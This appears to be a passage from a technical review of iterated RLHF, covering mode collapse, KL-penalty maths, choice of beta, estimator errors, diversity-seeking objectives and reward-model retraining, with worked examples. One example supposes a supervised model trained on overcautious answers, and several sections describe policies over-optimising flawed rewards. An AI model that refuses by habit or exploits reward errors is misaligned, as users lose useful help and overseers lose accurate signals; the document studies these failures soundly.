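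| Rounds | A: see a therapist | B: talk to the flatmate | C: change the subject | Average score | Variance of scores | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.58 | 0.42 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% | 1.85 | 0.16 | 1.22 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.7% | under 0.01% | 1.99 | 0.007 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.005% | under 0.01% | 2.00 | 0.00005 | 1.00 |

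The first round improves the policy because it removes most of the useless response C. Later rounds replace the good response B with A, and average utility falls below its starting value even though the average score rises throughout. Early gains followed by a decline, as in the majority-vote experiments, can therefore occur without any change in the reward, because a flawed reward can score the worst responses correctly and still misjudge which are best.

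Ferbach and colleagues prove that the loop always heads for zero variance. They state the result for exp(r), whose largest possible value is exp(r*):

E_{t+1}[exp(r)] ≥ E_t[exp(r)] + ((K − 1)/K) · Var_t[exp(r)] / exp(r*)

Each round raises the average by at least an amount proportional to the variance. The average cannot rise above exp(r*), so the variance must shrink to zero. In the limit, the model produces only the highest-reward outputs among those it could produce at the start. Outputs that tie for the highest reward keep their original proportions, assuming that each new model fits its data exactly.

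The proof holds for any bounded reward, so a loop of this kind settles on narrow outputs whether its reward is good or bad. If people made the picks in the flatmate example according to the true utilities, the loop would settle just as narrowly on B.

The researchers experimented with CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes, generating 50,000 images per round and selecting 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the picture showed an aeroplane, the model came to produce almost only aeroplanes. They then rewarded the classifier's confidence in whichever class it chose. This reward does not explicitly favour any class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the classes' shares of the images diverged over the rounds.

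Mixing real data into each round prevents the complete collapse. Suppose every training set contains λ picked outputs for each real one. No output's probability can then fall below 1/(1 + λ) of its share in the real data. With a λ of one half, and the reference policy's responses standing in for the real data, B in the flatmate example would never fall below 22%. The same floor protects C, so the loop gives up some improvement in exchange for variety. Ferbach and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the model can move when λ is below 1/(K − 1):

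KL(p_t ‖ p_ref) ≤ −log(1 − λ(K − 1))

With two options per pick and a λ of one half, the limit is 0.69 nats. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with that λ, the ten classes stayed roughly equal, and the average reward rose before levelling off.

This theory covers only half of iterated RLHF, since the loop never retrains a reward model.

### How human labels would change these results

In majority voting and self-rewarding, the model supplies its own labels, which is the strongest reason not to generalise from them to RLHF. In RLHF, a person who sees a wrong answer next to a right one can prefer the right one, even if the policy rarely gives it. In the DAPO experiment, replacing the votes with true answers prevented the collapse on the same problems.

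Models can improve even when many of their training labels are wrong. Rahman and colleagues replaced the correct answers to some problems with the model's own most common wrong answers. With up to 30% of the answers corrupted, most models did almost as well as with clean labels. The Qwen models kept their gains on maths and science at 70%, but Llama's results worsened once corruption reached 50%.

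Shafayat and colleagues went further and fixed all the labels in advance, using majority votes by the model before training. Training stayed stable, and the model performed about as well as it did at its best with live voting. The fixed labels contained many mistakes, so mistakes alone do not cause the collapse, which happens when the labels change with the policy. Both remedies in *Co-rewarding* weaken that connection. One takes the vote from answers to a rephrased version of the question, and the other takes it from a slowly updated copy of the policy.

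In RLHF, people's preferences do not change with the policy in this way, but the policy generates the responses they compare, which limits what it can learn from even perfect labels. Rahman and colleagues removed every problem that a model failed in all 16 attempts, because a reward of zero on every sample gives the policy no signal to learn from. Grading against true answers therefore helps only while the policy still gets some right, and human comparisons likewise cannot favor a good response that the policy never samples.

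Comparisons also give less information than an answer key. An answer key marks a final answer of 0 as wrong even when every sample gives it, but a comparison between two responses that both end in 0 cannot count against that answer. Comparisons could not count against the therapist recommendation for the same reason. If the science experiment had used comparisons, its policy could have kept answering 0 unless people could reject both responses or compare them with one from another source.

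Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of the DAPO problems, about 170, with their true answers, and this was enough to detect the collapse. Accuracy on those problems peaked at nearly the same step as accuracy on all the other tests, so stopping training there kept most of the gain.

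## What the KL penalty prevents and what it allows

The KL penalty is the usual defence against a narrowing policy. It keeps the probability of every response above zero, but some responses may still be too rare for labellers to see. How rare they become depends on the penalty's weight β, the gaps between reward scores, and whether developers replace the reference policy between rounds.

### The policy that training aims for

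For a single prompt, the KL-penalised objective is a sum over responses:

Σ π(y) · [r(y) − β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y))]

To find the best policy, multiply each response's reference probability by exp(r(y)/β), then divide by the total, Z, so that the results sum to 1:

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β · log(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β · log Z. When this replaces r(y) in the objective, the reference probabilities cancel, leaving

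β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*)

Only the second term depends on the policy, and it costs nothing when π equals π\*, so the best policy is π\* itself.

Z is the same for every response to the prompt, so it drops out when two responses are compared:

log(π\*(y1)/π\*(y2)) = log(π_ref(y1)/π_ref(y2)) + (r(y1) − r(y2))/β

The trained policy's log-odds between two responses are the reference policy's log-odds plus the score gap divided by β. The same formula holds between groups of responses when all the responses within a group have the same score, such as all the ways of phrasing a recommendation to see a therapist.

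*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash et al., 2025) shows how small score gaps can reduce variety. If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy, the odds of the higher-scoring one over the other after training grow exponentially with the score gap. With a β of 0.001, which the paper describes as common, a gap of 0.1 makes the higher-scoring response about 10^43 times as likely as the other.

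If two responses have the same score, the second term is zero, so they keep their reference odds whatever β is. If the reference policy gives one correct proof a hundred times as often as another with the same score, a perfectly trained policy will too.

When a rarer response has a higher reward than a more familiar one, which of them the policy favors depends on β. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, the familiar response had a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of −4.05, and the rarer one had 1.0 and −5.95. The formula makes them equally likely when β is 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. As predicted, the policy switched from the familiar response to the rarer one as β went from 0.15 to 0.10.

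### Whether the penalty prevents collapse

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) defends the penalty, pointing out that plain reward maximisation would collapse the policy even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and training explored every possibility.

"RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference" interprets the optimal policy under the penalty, π\*, as a Bayesian posterior. The reference policy is the prior, and exp(r/β) is the evidence about what people want, where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. On this view, training approximates a whole distribution instead of searching for one best answer, which explains why the penalty preserves the original model's fluency and diversity.

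*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference policy gives every response a probability above zero, so does the penalised optimum, and concludes that the policy cannot collapse onto a few responses. But a probability above zero can still be negligible. In the flatmate example, the optimum at β = 0.1 gives B, the advice to talk to the flatmate, a probability of 0.000045, so labellers would almost never see B.

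GX-Chen and colleagues set a stricter standard, counting a solution as varied only if every high-reward response has a high probability. They show that the optimum often fails this test at common settings. Korbak and colleagues use the same formula for the optimum to show that the penalty rules out total collapse. The two results are compatible because the optimum can come close to total collapse without reaching it. Korbak and colleagues' claim about preserving diversity is too strong when β is small compared with the score gaps, and the title of GX-Chen and colleagues' paper is too strong when β is large.

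The Bayesian reading helps explain why β matters so much. Under the Bradley-Terry model, exp(r(y1) − r(y2)) is the odds that labellers prefer y1 to y2. Dividing the score gap by β raises those odds to the power 1/β, so a β of 0.1 has the same effect as counting the evidence ten times. Someone who did that would soon be almost certain of a conclusion the evidence only weakly supports. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers little guidance on choosing settings such as β.

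*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao et al., 2024) calls the extreme case *preference collapse*. Suppose 60% of labellers prefer one of two answers, 40% prefer the other, and the reward model has learned this exactly. If the reference policy gives both answers equally often, the optimal policy gives the majority's answer 98.3% of the time at β = 0.1 and 99.97% of the time at β = 0.05. The minority's preference almost vanishes from the outputs even though the reward model is accurate.

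Under *preference matching*, if 60% of labellers prefer one answer and 40% prefer the other, the policy gives the two answers 60% and 40% of the time. A KL penalty with β = 1 achieves this only if the reference policy is evenly split between them, because the optimal policy multiplies the labellers' preference odds by the reference policy's odds. Matching makes sense for questions of taste but is less attractive for questions of fact, where a false answer that 20% of labellers prefer to the true one would appear 20% of the time.

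Wang and colleagues prove a similar result for their path-finding models. After training with the penalty, each possible next step has either zero probability or a probability proportional to

(its probability in the base model) · exp(p/β)

where p is the chance that the policy completes a valid path after taking that step. If the policy always succeeds after any of several steps, p is 1 for all of them, and they keep their odds from the base model. In the experiments, a stronger penalty left the model with more distinct correct paths but lower accuracy on its training pairs. Wang and colleagues therefore expect the penalty to help when the base model is already capable and to hold training back when it is weak.

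### How β changes the flatmate example

The flatmate example shows how β affects the labelled data when the reward model wrongly scores A (see a therapist) one point above B. The four policies below are the same as those after 1, 2, 5 and 10 rounds of imitation in the previous section.

| β | Probability of B | KL from the reference policy | Pairs comparing A with B, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
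| 1 | 24.5% | 0.27 nats | 326 |
| 0.5 | 11.7% | 0.66 nats | 203 |
| 0.2 | 0.67% | 1.06 nats | 13 |
| 0.1 | 0.0045% | 1.10 nats | 0.09 |

At β = 0.2 the policy is hardly better than at 0.1, but 13 of the 1,000 pairs now compare A with B. Labellers would choose B in about 12 of them, which is probably enough to reverse the reward model's ranking. Once the reward model scores B two points above A, the next policy gives B, the better answer, almost every time, though its outputs are just as narrow as before.

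KL divergence barely reflects the difference. It rises only from 1.06 nats at β = 0.2 to 1.10 at β = 0.1, while the number of informative pairs falls by a factor of about 150. The divergence reaches its maximum of log 3, or 1.10 nats, when the policy gives only A, so it can barely increase as the last alternatives disappear.

The example also gives a rough lower limit for β. If the reference policy gives two responses equally often and the worse one leads by a score gap g, then n pairs contain about 2n · exp(−g/β) comparisons between them. To expect at least one, developers need

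β ≥ g / log(2n)

For a one-point gap, the limit on β is about 0.13 with 1,000 pairs and 0.07 with a million, so a thousand times as many labels would let the developers only halve β. The pairs can come from different prompts, as long as the reward model makes the same error on every prompt.

At the β of 0.05 that Stiennon and colleagues used, developers would need about 240 million pairs to get one informative comparison about a one-point error. Real loops should need fewer, because PPO stops short of the exact optimum. How many fewer depends on when training stops, so developers cannot calculate it from β and have to measure the variety of the samples.

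### Replacing the reference policy each round

So far the reference policy has stayed the same. Some developers replace it with the latest policy at the start of each round, which lets the policy move further from where it began. If r1 and r2 are the scores in two successive rounds, the first optimum is proportional to π_ref · exp(r1/β). Using it as the next reference gives

π2 ∝ π_ref · exp(r1/β) · exp(r2/β) = π_ref · exp((r1 + r2)/β)

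If retraining leaves the scores unchanged, two rounds at β = 0.2 produce the same policy as one round at β = 0.1. After k rounds, the effective penalty strength is β/k, so the constraint keeps weakening even though the configured β stays at 0.2. In Bayesian terms, each round uses the previous round's posterior as its prior and counts the same evidence again.

Whether this does harm depends on how much the developers learn between rounds. If they labelled 1,000 pairs after the first round, they would expect 13 to compare A with B, and could correct the error in time. If they labelled only 50, they would expect 0.7 such pairs, with a 51% chance of getting none. If they got none, the scores would stay the same, and the second policy would give B only 0.0045% of the time. They would then expect only 0.0045 comparisons of A with B in the next 50 pairs.

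If the reference policy stayed fixed, the second policy would match the first, and each new batch would have the same 49% chance of including an informative pair. The chance of seeing no informative pair in five batches would be about 3.5%. With a moving reference, nearly all the chance of correction comes from the first batch.

Moving the reference also resets the measured KL divergence. The second policy is 1.10 nats from the original reference policy but only 0.006 nats from the first round's policy, so a developer who looked only at the latest round would conclude that training had hardly changed the policy. Also measuring divergence from the original reference would avoid that mistake. Restarting the policy's weights from the supervised model would not undo the narrowing if the new reference stayed in place, because the optimum depends on the reference, not on where training starts.

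A corrected reward model also takes longer to change the policy when the reference moves. Suppose the new labels put B half a point ahead of A. With a fixed reference and β = 0.2, the next policy would give B 92% of the time. With a moving reference, the old one-point error still counts, so A remains half a point ahead in total and the policy gives A 92% of the time. It would reach an even split after one more round and favour B after two.

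Moving the reference can still improve performance. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) note in *A Comedy of Estimators* that regular resets can close the performance gap between training with a penalty and training without one. In *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, Zhang et al. (2026) include repeated reference updates in a method that beats a strong baseline by up to six percentage points on competition mathematics. The method also makes other changes, so the updates may not account for much of that gain. Both studies based rewards on checking answers, which makes a persistent scoring error less likely than with a learned reward model.

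### Setting β

Developers can fix β or adjust it during training. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of a course on post-training, describes how the 2019 work on fine-tuning from human preferences used a target divergence and a controller:

e = (KL − target)/target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

When the policy drifts too far, β grows by up to 2% per update, so it takes at least 35 updates to double. The controller's main advantage is that it corrects for the scale of the rewards. The solution depends on r and β only through r/β, so if a retrained reward model spread its scores twice as widely, the same fixed β would have half the effect. A controller with the same target would double β and bring the policy back to where it was.

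A KL target does not guarantee variety on every prompt, because the controller measures average divergence. A policy could collapse on the few prompts where scores differ most and hardly change on the rest. If the reference is updated each round, the policy can also diverge by the target amount again each time.

According to Lambert, practice has since moved back to a small fixed β, and many recipes that train on verifiable rewards have no KL penalty at all. He cites GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two large open models, as examples. When his own team trained agents to operate a computer terminal, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they left it out of the final recipe. He attributes the trend partly to verifiable rewards being much harder to over-optimise than reward models. That reasoning does not apply to iterated RLHF, where errors in the reward model are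 the main concern.

### Errors in computing the penalty

The β that developers set may not be the β that they get. There are too many possible responses to calculate the KL divergence exactly, so training code estimates it from samples. Shah and colleagues compare two common estimators, both of which are right on average. If ρ is the reference policy's probability for a token divided by the current policy's, then

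K1 = −log ρ

K3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ

K3 is often less noisy. But training uses the estimator's gradient, which can be wrong even when the estimate is correct, depending on where the code puts the estimate. Some implementations subtract the estimate from the reward. Others add it to the loss and differentiate it directly, which ignores that changing the policy also changes which responses it samples.

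With K1 in the loss, this mistake removes the penalty altogether. The penalty's gradient is the average of ∇ log π(y) over the policy's own samples, which is always zero because the probabilities sum to 1 however the parameters change. A developer could set β to 0.2 and see a plausible KL value in the logs while the penalty adds noise to training and does nothing to pull the policy back.

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with strengths from 0.05 to 1.

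| Estimator and position | Gradient | What happened in training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct | Stable, best results |
| K1 in the loss | Zero on average | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse at every strength |
| K3 in the loss | Wrong | Stable, weaker results |

GRPO popularized using K3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, replacing it with K1 in the reward gave Qwen average relative accuracy gains of 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside its training. Llama's gains were 16% and 4%. "Collapse" here means a collapse in accuracy, since the experiments did not measure the variety of outputs. The results are still a good reason to check how the KL penalty is implemented before drawing conclusions from the value of β.

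### When the reference policy is at fault

Raising β to avoid the dangers of a small one also makes the reference policy's mistakes harder to correct, because the KL penalty discourages any departure from that policy. Shah and colleagues found that a higher β gave lower accuracy in both stable configurations.

Suppose the supervised model in the flatmate example had learned from overcautious answers and gave A 98% of the time and B and C 1% each. Suppose the reward model has the correct scores of 1, 3 and 0. At β = 1, the trained policy would still give A 93% of the time and B only 7%. B overtakes A only when β falls below 2/log 98, or about 0.44, and at β = 0.2 the policy gives B 99.6% of the time. This β is therefore a good choice with the correct scores, even though it kept training from reaching a good policy when the scores were wrong.

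The right β depends on whether the reward model or the reference policy is more likely to be wrong, and developers cannot tell this from the training loop. A large β limits how much the policy can improve in one round, which is one reason to replace the reference policy. Replacing it only after the reward model has passed a test on varied responses would be safer than replacing it on a fixed schedule.

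### Objectives that aim for variety directly

*Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) shows that RLHF is a special case of *distribution matching*, in which developers choose a target distribution and train the policy to approximate it. Developers who want varied outputs could therefore choose a different target instead of tuning β.

One simple change is to reverse the direction of the KL penalty. The *forward* KL divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over the reference policy's responses, so it grows without limit if the policy stops giving one of them. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the optimum:

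π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

Here Λ is a constant, larger than the highest score, that makes the probabilities sum to 1. A low-scoring response now loses probability roughly in proportion to its score gap instead of exponentially. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have largely overlooked other divergences as a way to keep models from solving fewer problems over many attempts as their single-attempt performance improves.

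GX-Chen and colleagues warn that a forward penalty does not guarantee variety either, and propose changing the rewards. In *mode anchored reward augmentation* (MARA), developers choose a score threshold for good responses. They pick the good response z that the reference policy gives most often as an anchor, and give every good response y the reward

r(z) + β · (log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y))

The correction cancels the differences in probability that the reference policy assigns to good responses, so the optimal policy gives them all the same probability. Responses below the threshold keep their original rewards.

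*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward pushes the policy towards collapse, and that a KL penalty only opposes that pressure. Its method divides each outcome's reward by the policy's current probability of producing it, so rare outcomes count for more. Without a KL penalty, a policy trained this way produces each outcome with probability proportional to its reward.

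Applying these formulas to the flatmate example, with the reward model's wrong scores and an even reference policy, gives the following results.

| Objective | A | B | C | Pairs comparing A with B, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 99.995% | 0.0045% | under 0.01% | 0.09 |
| Forward KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 95.1% | 3.2% | 1.6% | 61 |
| MARA with a threshold of 1 | 50% | 50% | under 0.01% | 500 |
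| Probability proportional to reward | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0% | 444 |

All three alternatives would expose the error in the next round. Under the forward penalty, the policy still gives A nearly every time, so it has collapsed by GX-Chen and colleagues' standard, but it produces hundreds of times as many informative pairs as under the usual penalty. The two penalties are not equally strong at the same β, but the difference in how B's share changes with β matters more. Halving β halves B's share under the forward penalty and divides it by about 22,000 under the usual one.

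The other two rows depend on choices that are hard to make for a learned reward model. With a threshold of 2, MARA would count only A as good and collapse onto it. Making probabilities proportional to rewards requires a meaningful zero, which Bradley-Terry scores lack. Adding ten points to every score would change the last row to 36%, 33% and 30%, with the useless response C almost as common as A.

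The measured gains are smaller than readers might expect from the table above. GX-Chen and colleagues first asked Qwen2.5-3B to produce 1 or 2 at random and rewarded both equally. All but one of the ordinary runs collapsed to a single number, while many MARA runs produced the two almost equally often. They then trained Qwen3-1.7B on creative requests with a learned reward model. The next table compares the results with those of RLOO, an ordinary policy-gradient method.

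| | Distinct kinds of answer | Diversity of meaning (embeddings) | Score from a second reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.01 | 0.220 | 1.17 |
| RLOO | 3.88 | 0.192 | 1.28 |
| MARA with the usual penalty | 4.14 | 0.186 | 1.45 |
| MARA with the forward penalty | 4.62 | 0.193 | 1.60 |

With a standard error of about 0.25 on each count of distinct answers, only the forward version shows a fairly clear gain over RLOO, and neither version improved embedding diversity. This may be because MARA equalises the probabilities of whole responses, not of ideas. If one idea has a thousand good wordings and another has ten, a policy that gives all 1,010 responses equally often will express the first idea 99% of the time.

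*Diverse Preference Optimization* avoids having to choose a target distribution by changing which pairs the policy trains on. The method samples a group of responses, then takes the most unusual one above a quality threshold as "chosen" and the most typical one below a threshold as "rejected". Lanchantin and colleagues report 45.6% more diverse personal attributes in character descriptions and 74.6% more diverse stories, with win rates similar to those of standard methods. Developers still have to decide what counts as unusual, and a measure based on wording could reward new phrasing instead of new ideas.

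Another option is mode-conditioned training, which teaches a policy to give different kinds of answer under different labels in the prompt. *Forty Shades of Blue* did this with numbered roles. In an iterated loop, developers could pair responses from different roles, so that labellers compared different answers even if each role gave only one. The labellers' comparisons would be informative only if the roles differed in a respect that the reward model scored incorrectly.

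Most of these methods can only work with responses that the policy still produces. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026), for example, adds a term that spreads probability within each sampled group according to the rewards. The term approximates a forward KL divergence from a reward-based target, because the exact version would require samples from the target. If a policy gives B 0.0045% of the time, a group of 16 samples has only a 0.07% chance of containing it. In the other groups, such a term can change B's share relative to A's only through parameters that the responses share, so developers would need to add it before the policy collapses.

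## Choosing the data and the starting point for each new round

Developers can train the next reward model on more than the current policy's responses. They can keep old comparisons or collect labels on responses that the policy has stopped giving. They can also restart the policy from an earlier version. Of the two studies most directly relevant to these choices, one simulates four rounds of RLHF under different settings, and the other analyses what happens when a policy is trained without accounting for its effect on the next reward model.

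### Four simulated rounds

Wolf and colleagues first fine-tuned a policy with 410 million parameters on example answers from AlpacaFarm, a public collection of instructions. In each round, the policy gave two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters chose between them. The reward models trained on these choices had only 70 or 160 million parameters. The researchers then trained the policy with PPO for 6,000 steps before the next round. Most settings ran for four rounds with eight random seeds.

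The team varied three decisions:

| Decision | Options |
|---|---|
| Which comparisons train the reward model | The latest round's only; all rounds' pooled; an equal share from each round, adding up to one round's worth |
| Which reward model scores the policy | The latest; the average or the lowest of all the reward models' scores; one model whose weights are the average of all of theirs |
| Where the policy starts | The supervised model; the last policy; a point between the last round's start and its end |

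The trained and gold reward models can agree on average while disagreeing about the highest-scoring responses, which matter most because PPO seeks them out. The team therefore also compared the full distributions of scores. They rescaled each model's scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and calculated the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD):

MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2 · E[k(a, b)]

Here a and a′ are scores from the trained reward model, b and b′ are scores from the gold reward model, and k is a similarity function that equals 1 for identical scores and falls towards 0 as the difference between them grows. If the two distributions match, scores from different models are as similar on average as scores from the same model, and the MMD is zero.

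This measure does not account for which response received which score. Suppose a reward model swapped the true utilities of A and B in the flatmate example, scoring A at 3 and B at 1. It would give scores of 3, 1 and 0 equally often on the reference policy's responses, just as a perfect reward model would. The MMD would be zero even though the model ranked the two best responses in the wrong order.

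### How much pooling helped

With pooled comparisons and a restart from the supervised model, the policy earned more gold reward each round at a given KL divergence, although the gains flattened after about three rounds. In the first round, gold reward fell below zero once the policy was more than about 200 nats from the supervised model. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at that distance, whichever comparisons the team used. The rise in gold reward shows that the policy was improving, which the narrowing gap between trained and gold scores could not have shown on its own.

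Within each round, however, MMD fell as the policy's outputs approached those in the reward model's training data, then rose as the policy moved past them. The rise was fastest in the first round but occurred in every round, so even the fourth reward model was unreliable for responses far enough from its training data.

Pooling all the comparisons gave the highest gold reward, especially between 50 and 200 nats. But by the fourth round the pooled set had 4,000 comparisons and the latest round's had 1,000, so pooling changed both the amount of data and its variety. The equal-share option, which took about 250 comparisons from each round, helps separate the two effects. It did slightly better than using only the latest 1,000 but worse than pooling. Pooling's advantage therefore seems to come mostly from having more labels and partly from variety. Variety might matter more in a loop where each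 policy continues from the last, because the data could become less varied from round to round.

In this study, the runs that used only the latest comparisons came closest to the failure at issue. Their MMD stayed low throughout training in the final round, but the policy earned less gold reward than with pooling. Narrow outputs could explain this, but so could a reward model whose scores had the right spread but were assigned to some of the wrong responses. MMD cannot detect that error, which is more likely with a quarter of the labels. Wolf and colleagues did not measure diversity and ran only four seeds in this setting, so their results do not support one explanation over the other.

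Combining reward models worked less well than combining data. For reward models with 70 million parameters, averaging the scores or the weights did about as well as using only the latest model. By the fourth round, using the average or the lowest score from models with 160 million parameters did nearly as well as combining the data. However, combining scores requires every old reward model to score every response during policy training.

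### Continuing from the last policy

Starting each round from the previous round's policy worked worst. With equal shares of data from each round, that policy over-optimised again in the second round, and its mean gold reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth. A policy that used the same data mix but restarted from the supervised model improved every round.

Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to entropy falling during prolonged optimisation, but they report no entropy measurements. Low entropy would explain why the policy stopped improving. But a policy can also produce responses that are varied and bad, like the one that wrote nearly random tokens in the majority-vote experiments. If the policy was varied but over-optimised, the new labels would compare bad responses with other bad responses, and might give the reward model little information about what better responses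 look like. Sampling several responses per prompt from the third-round policy would have distinguished low entropy from varied but bad output.

The KL penalty probably did not cause the failure. When the policy started from an intermediate point, the team measured divergence from that point. If they did the same for continued policies, the penalty would have pulled each one towards its over-optimised predecessor. But their β was 0.0001, so even a divergence of 200 nats reduced the reward by only 0.02 points.

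*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect entropy to fall when DPO is repeated with the latest policy as the next reference. If preferences rank the responses consistently, the log-odds between responses next to each other in the ranking grow by at least a fixed amount each round, and the policy's entropy goes to zero. But the policy in that proof ends up giving the top-ranked response, so low entropy alone does not explain low gold reward. There must be another cause, such as a reward model that ranks the wrong response first.

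Starting from an intermediate point helped only partly. Gold reward rose steadily on average, and more so with the larger reward model, but the seeds that had badly over-optimised did not recover.

### Anticipating the next reward model

Gauthier and colleagues ask what a policy would do if its training took the next reward model into account. They treat the loop as a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader moves first, knowing how a follower will respond. The policy, with parameters θ, is the leader. The follower is the reward model, which responds with the parameters φ\*(θ) that best fit the labels on the policy's outputs. If J is the usual KL-penalised objective, the leader maximises

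F(θ) = J(θ, φ\*(θ))

A change in θ affects F in two ways. It changes which responses the current reward model scores, and it changes the data that shape the next reward model. The chain rule gives one term for each:

dF/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) · (dφ\*/dθ)

PPO follows only the first term. Gauthier and colleagues call the second the *parameter-steering* term, and they call the failure that can result from dropping it *alignment collapse*. Alignment collapse is a loss of quality and need not involve mode collapse.

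The exact steering term is too expensive to compute for a large model. For a reward model that learns from ratings, a simple approximation adds this correction to each response's reward:

−κ · (r(y) − U(y)) · ‖∇r(y)‖²

Here U(y) is the true utility, κ sets the strength of the correction, and the last factor measures how far training on a response would move its own score. The correction lowers the reward for overrated responses and raises it for underrated ones. If the last factor is 1 in the flatmate example, A's reward falls from 2 to 2 − κ and B's rises from 1 to 1 + 2κ, so B overtakes A once κ is above one third. Training with this correction is called *foresighted policy optimisation* (FPO).

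Developers do not know U, so a second version of FPO estimates the error from the reward model's last update. If a score has just fallen, it was probably too high. This version needs labels that change the scores, and a collapsed loop produces few of them. When every pair compares A with itself, retraining leaves the gap between A and B unchanged, so the estimated correction is zero.

### A bad stopping point with no prediction error

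Gauthier and colleagues prove in an appendix (Proposition D.10) that ordinary retraining can settle on a poor policy. They consider a policy that gives a single response y, represented as a list of numbers. The reward model scores it as w · y, where w is a list of weights. The penalty is (β/2)‖y‖², which they show is the limit of the KL penalty for a policy with almost no randomness. The policy's best response to the weights w is then y = w/β.

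Raters report the true utility U(y), and the reward model takes one small step of size η to reduce its squared error. Leaving out weight decay, the step is

w_new = w + η · (U(y) − w · y) · y

Because y is w/β, the new weights are a multiple of the old ones:

w_new = w · [1 + (η/β) · (U(y) − w · y)]

The weights can therefore grow or shrink, but their direction never changes. Every later response lies on a line determined by the first reward model. The process stops when the reward model's error is zero, that is, when U(y) equals w · y.

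An example in which each response is a pair of numbers shows how this can affect quality. Suppose the ideal response is (3, 1), and a response at distance d from it has utility 10 · exp(−0.3 · d²). Let β be 0.2 and η be 0.005. The reward model's initial weights are (0.5, 0), so it starts out ignoring the second number.

| Retraining steps | Response | Score | True utility | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
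| 0 | (2.50, 0) | 1.25 | 6.87 | 5.62 |
| 2 | (3.26, 0) | 2.13 | 7.26 | 5.13 |
| 4 | (4.02, 0) | 3.24 | 5.41 | 2.17 |
| 6 | (4.35, 0) | 3.79 | 4.27 | 0.48 |
| 10 | (4.44, 0) | 3.95 | 3.96 | 0.02 |

The error shrinks at every step shown, while utility first rises slightly and then falls to little more than half its starting value. The reward model ends up performatively stable, since no other weights could fit the policy's one response better. The second weight stays at zero because the second number in every response the policy gives is zero, so the ratings don't affect that weight. One rating of the ideal response would have raised it.

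The ideal response, by contrast, is not stable. Weights of (0.6, 0.2) would produce it, but they would score it at only 2. Retraining would raise both weights to bring the score closer to 10, which would push the policy past the target.

The failure here occurs because the reward model can only represent "further is better" and the responses never vary. It differs from the general mechanism Gauthier and colleagues describe, in which a policy exploits responses that the reward model overrates, because here the reward model underrates the response until the very end. The proof also assumes small steps, a starting response short of the stopping point, and a reward model that still underrates the response when the policy passes the best point on its line.

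Foresight would help in this setting. A reward model that fits its single response perfectly gives that response a score equal to its true utility, so a leader that anticipated this would choose the response with the highest utility after the penalty. The argument relies on ratings, so it does not directly apply to ordinary RLHF, which uses comparisons.

### What the simulations found

Gauthier and colleagues first simulated a linear reward model in which each response was a list of 50 numbers, and only three of those numbers affected utility in the way people intended. Under ordinary training, the policy put more and more weight on the other 47, and its utility fell. With FPO, the policy settled close to the ideal.

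The second simulation used a small neural network as the reward model, with two hidden layers of 32 units, and each response was a list of 10 numbers. Each of the 4,000 iterations added five new responses, and the network learned from the latest 50. The ordinary policy moved towards the ideal response and then drifted away, while FPO converged to it. Both simulations gave FPO the true utility, so they test the idea of steering rather than a method that developers could use.

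The researchers also varied the reward model and its memory under ordinary training, over five seeds. Widening the layers to 256 units largely removed the failure. Keeping the small network but training it on every response collected so far also largely removed it, so the network's size was not the only cause. Increasing the memory from one response to 500 did not reliably help. Five hundred responses cover only the last 100 iterations, and the policy's random variation shrank from 0.1 to 0.001 over the run, so late in the run the memory probably held near-copies of one response. The full history also included early responses, from before the policy had settled.

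The last experiment used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct as the policy. For each of 500 prompts, the policy wrote eight short responses and learned to imitate the highest-scoring one. The reward model compared that response with one from a frozen copy of the original model, so every label came from a mixed pair. Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, then judged the trained policies' answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

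FPO with access to the true preferences won 440 comparisons against ordinary training and lost 256, a win rate of 63.2% excluding ties. The version that estimates the error won 242 and lost 201, or 54.6%, with 374 ties. Counting each tie as half a win lowers that rate to 52.5%. The reported p-value for this version, 0.029, comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.06. Each method was trained only once, so the tests cannot show whether another run would give the same result.

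The set-up limits what we can conclude about RLHF from these win rates. Only the last layer of the reward model was trainable. The preferences came from a frozen language model, which scored each response by the probability it assigned to the text. A policy that maximized this score would write the most predictable text possible, so the preferences consist entirely of the typicality bias described in an earlier section. It is unclear why fitting such preferences better should make answers more truthful.

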